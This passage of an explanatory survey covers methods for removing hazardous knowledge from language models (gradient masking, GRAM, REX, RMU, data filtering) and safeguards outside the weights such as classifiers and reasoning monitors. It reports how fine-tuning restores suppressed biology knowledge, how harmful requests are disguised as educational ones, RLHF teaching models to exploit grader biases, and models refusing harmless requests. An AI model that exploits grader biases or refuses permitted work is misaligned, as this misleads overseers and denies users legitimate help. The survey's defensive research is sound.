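The third group makes the method tolerant of labelling errors. Once labelled biology has made the reserved parameters useful for biology, unlabelled biology tends to change those parameters most, even without masking. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the equivalent of less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The leakage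 shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

### The Wikipedia experiment

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7 per cent of the text as biology. The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They compared masking against a weak data filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

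As intended, the masked model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model. On the related subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It therefore kept some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter discarded, but learned less biology from articles on those subjects than the weakly filtered model did.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

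| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Relearning after masking took about two-thirds of that amount, and relearning after RMU took less than a tenth, so most of what the RMU model appeared to relearn must never have been removed.

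The difference between masking and the weak filter is much less certain. The masked model was also slightly worse at everything else, which could by itself slow relearning. To test this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, when they were as weak on general text as the masked model, and then fine-tuned them. In the later stages of relearning, the masked model progressed much like the weakly filtered one.

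Training with masking is also less efficient. The masked model's final loss on general subjects matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5 per cent less computation. By another estimate, masking slowed general learning by 6 per cent. Both filters slightly improved performance on general subjects, because the same amount of training covered a narrower range of text.

All of these results use loss as a proxy for capability. The models were too small to give meaningful answers on a test such as WMDP, so nobody knows how the higher loss would translate into failure at a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues checked that the increase was spread across many biology tokens, rather than coming from a few that had become extremely improbable.

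### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to larger models and several capabilities at once. Its method, GRAM, adds four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from one of these fields always updates that field's module and only sometimes updates the shared parameters. The developer can later switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations, each of which would need its own run with data filtering.

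When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text, GRAM's loss on the removed fields matched that of an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. The filtered model's loss matched that of an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through, because it learned from the unlabelled documents what the filter was meant to exclude.

Sixty per cent is stronger removal than it may sound, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is why removal looked weaker in their smallest models. With complete labels, the gap between kept and removed fields widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size.

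Small adapters, each trained on one field after the main model was pretrained without that field, worked about as well as GRAM when all the labels were available. They did worse when labels were missing or when several adapters were active together.

Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would reinforce the separation or erode it. A developer would need to test the removed capabilities again after post-training, as with a steering edit.

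### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Masking and GRAM require the developer to plan the removal before pretraining. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed a version for finished models called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight at a time. REX has four stages:

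1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most, compared with general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones, with the new experts switched off. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts, then use RMU on the hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.
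4. Put the new experts back, fine-tune the complete model as usual, and delete them again before releasing the public version.

The effect of deleting experts depended on where the knowledge was stored. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts after the second stage left a WMDP-Bio score of 64.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent after deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts.

The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5 when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 250 million tokens of instruction data.

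| Version | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| REX, experts put back during fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| REX, experts absent during fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the third row, which describes a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. The router sends related text to the new experts, so deleting those experts removes much of what the model relearns. But someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the fourth row is closer to their situation. In that row, the score rose by about 30 points.

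Before the RMU stage, deleting the experts had left the model with a score of 62.9 per cent, almost the same as its score in the fourth row. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, with 64.3 per cent before RMU and 64.6 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have restored the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, but not the knowledge in the deleted experts. It restored less in the third model, Gemma 4, so this explanation may not hold generally.

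### Confining RLHF to part of a network

Researchers working on gradient routing have suggested using it to limit what RLHF changes. If a model represented people in one region of the network and mathematics in another, a developer could let feedback on mathematical work update only the mathematical region. The feedback might still reward answers that appeal to the graders' biases, but the model should be less likely to learn to exploit those biases because the region that represents people wouldn't change.

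This would let developers specify which internal ability RLHF should change, which the RLHF objective doesn't allow. The idea is speculative, and Nadaf tried to prevent misalignment by projecting the gradient and failed, which is a reason for caution. A protected region would keep its weights but could still receive different inputs from the rest of the network. Developers would also have to create the separate regions first, and it isn't clear that candour and warmth, for example, could occupy different ones.

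### Whether the knowledge is separable

All these methods assume that a capability depends on knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. Patient records fit this assumption well, because the result of someone's blood test doesn't follow from the model's other knowledge and no other capability depends on it.

Dual-use science suits this approach less well, because the same virology helps people make vaccines and weapons. REX has this problem even though it stores hazardous knowledge separately. On Intern-S2, it scored 81.0 per cent on MMLU before fine-tuning, compared with 84.5 for the same RMU procedure without the new experts. The gap was concentrated in the ten biology and health subjects, where REX scored 68.2 per cent and RMU alone scored 85.8. On all other subjects, the two were within a point of each other. A developer who had promised to protect medical knowledge would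 consider this serious damage. RMU alone kept the biology and health knowledge, but fine-tuning then restored the hazardous knowledge.

Filtering had a similar effect in the Wikipedia experiment. The weak filter left every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment in the training data, but the model still became worse at predicting them, presumably because knowing biology helps with all three subjects.

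Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also raise the possibility that a model could work out the missing knowledge from harmless facts. A model can calculate the product of 17 and 23 without ever having read it, but it cannot work out a patient's date of birth by reasoning alone. Dangerous expertise probably includes both kinds of knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues do not measure how often models can reconstruct what a developer removed, but the risk should grow as models get better at reasoning.

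A model can also use information from its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts from the biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them, an ability that a biology student or a doctor would also need.

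Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts, so circuit breaking and data filtering complement each other. However, neither method worked, alone or combined, when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstracts.

The hospital should therefore run two tests. If its model can't recite a record without help, the removal may have worked. The model should still be able to summarise a record that a doctor pastes into the prompt, so doing this doesn't show that the removal failed.

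### Capability control as a separate goal

In a February 2026 position paper, Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. In their terms, alignment makes a model follow people's intentions and values, which requires different things in different contexts. Capability control sets limits that should hold in every context, even when someone deliberately tries to get past them. For example, the right answer to a question about how a virus spreads may depend on the setting, but detailed instructions for making a pathogen deadlier would be off limits to everyone.

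Siddiqui and colleagues worry that developers who treat limits on a model's capabilities as part of alignment will rely too much on post-training. They argue that RLHF at best suppresses an unwanted capability. They recommend combining post-training with controls on the training data and on the system around the finished model, because each has its own weaknesses.

The distinction separates the two running examples. Whether flattery is acceptable depends on context, since the assistant should still write a fawning speech on request, whereas the hospital wants a limit with no exceptions. This distinction differs from the one between suppression and removal, because a filter outside a model can enforce a fixed limit while the model keeps the capability. A fixed limit still requires judgement about context, since someone has to decide when an explanation of a virus becomes a set of instructions.

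Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate limits, because it would handle dangerous requests correctly. They reply that people can disguise a harmful request as an educational one. This is a good reason not to rely on the alignment of current models, but it doesn't refute a claim about perfect alignment. The second objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove cleanly. They reply that making a capability harder to recover is worthwhile even if removal is incomplete. The Wikipedia experiment supports this reply, since relearning took seven times as much text after masking as after RMU.

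They also conjecture that most of the alignment tax comes from capability control rather than alignment. Their evidence is that models refuse harmless requests, which they attribute to safety restrictions. But they report no experiment, and such refusals are only one part of that tax.

Training that did not restrict dangerous capabilities has also had side effects. Examples include the lost steerability in experiments by Dierking and colleagues, the missing investment warnings in Han's, and InstructGPT's lower scores in translation and reading comprehension. The side effects of capability control itself also vary. RMU left Qwen3.5's MMLU score unchanged, while REX lowered it by 5.2 points.

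To test the conjecture directly, researchers could give two copies of a base model the same training to be helpful, then add restrictions to only one. If the conjecture is right, the unrestricted copy should lose much less ability than the restricted one. The researchers would have to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Control outside the weights

A developer who runs the model for its users can restrict a capability without removing it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. With safeguards like these, a developer doesn't have to find where the model stores its knowledge of virology or separate that knowledge from medicine. The developer can also give a vaccine laboratory more access than the general public, and change that decision later without retraining the model.

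Siddiqui and colleagues describe several controls of this kind. A developer can put rules in the system prompt, use classifiers to check requests and responses, or monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These controls make mistakes, including blocking harmless requests, and can slow down responses. They also depend on the developer running the system, so they offer little protection once the weights are public. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider controlling the training data the most robust defence for open models.

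The developer can also control what information reaches the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a provider could train a model without dual-use knowledge, then let it consult a database of that knowledge only when serving trusted users. This approach benefits from the model's ability to use information in its prompt, which is a weakness of filtering in an open model.

The hospital could do the same with its records. It would retrain the model without them, keep them in a database, and let the model retrieve a record only for a clinician entitled to see it. It could also attach a confidentiality label to each record and pass the label on to any answer that draws on it, so that the system blocks the answer from anyone not entitled to see the record. Siddiqui and colleagues say that tracking information this way can sometimes guarantee that a rule holds, which no classifier can. But the guarantee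 depends on the labels being correct, and working out which records influenced an answer can take more computation than generating it.
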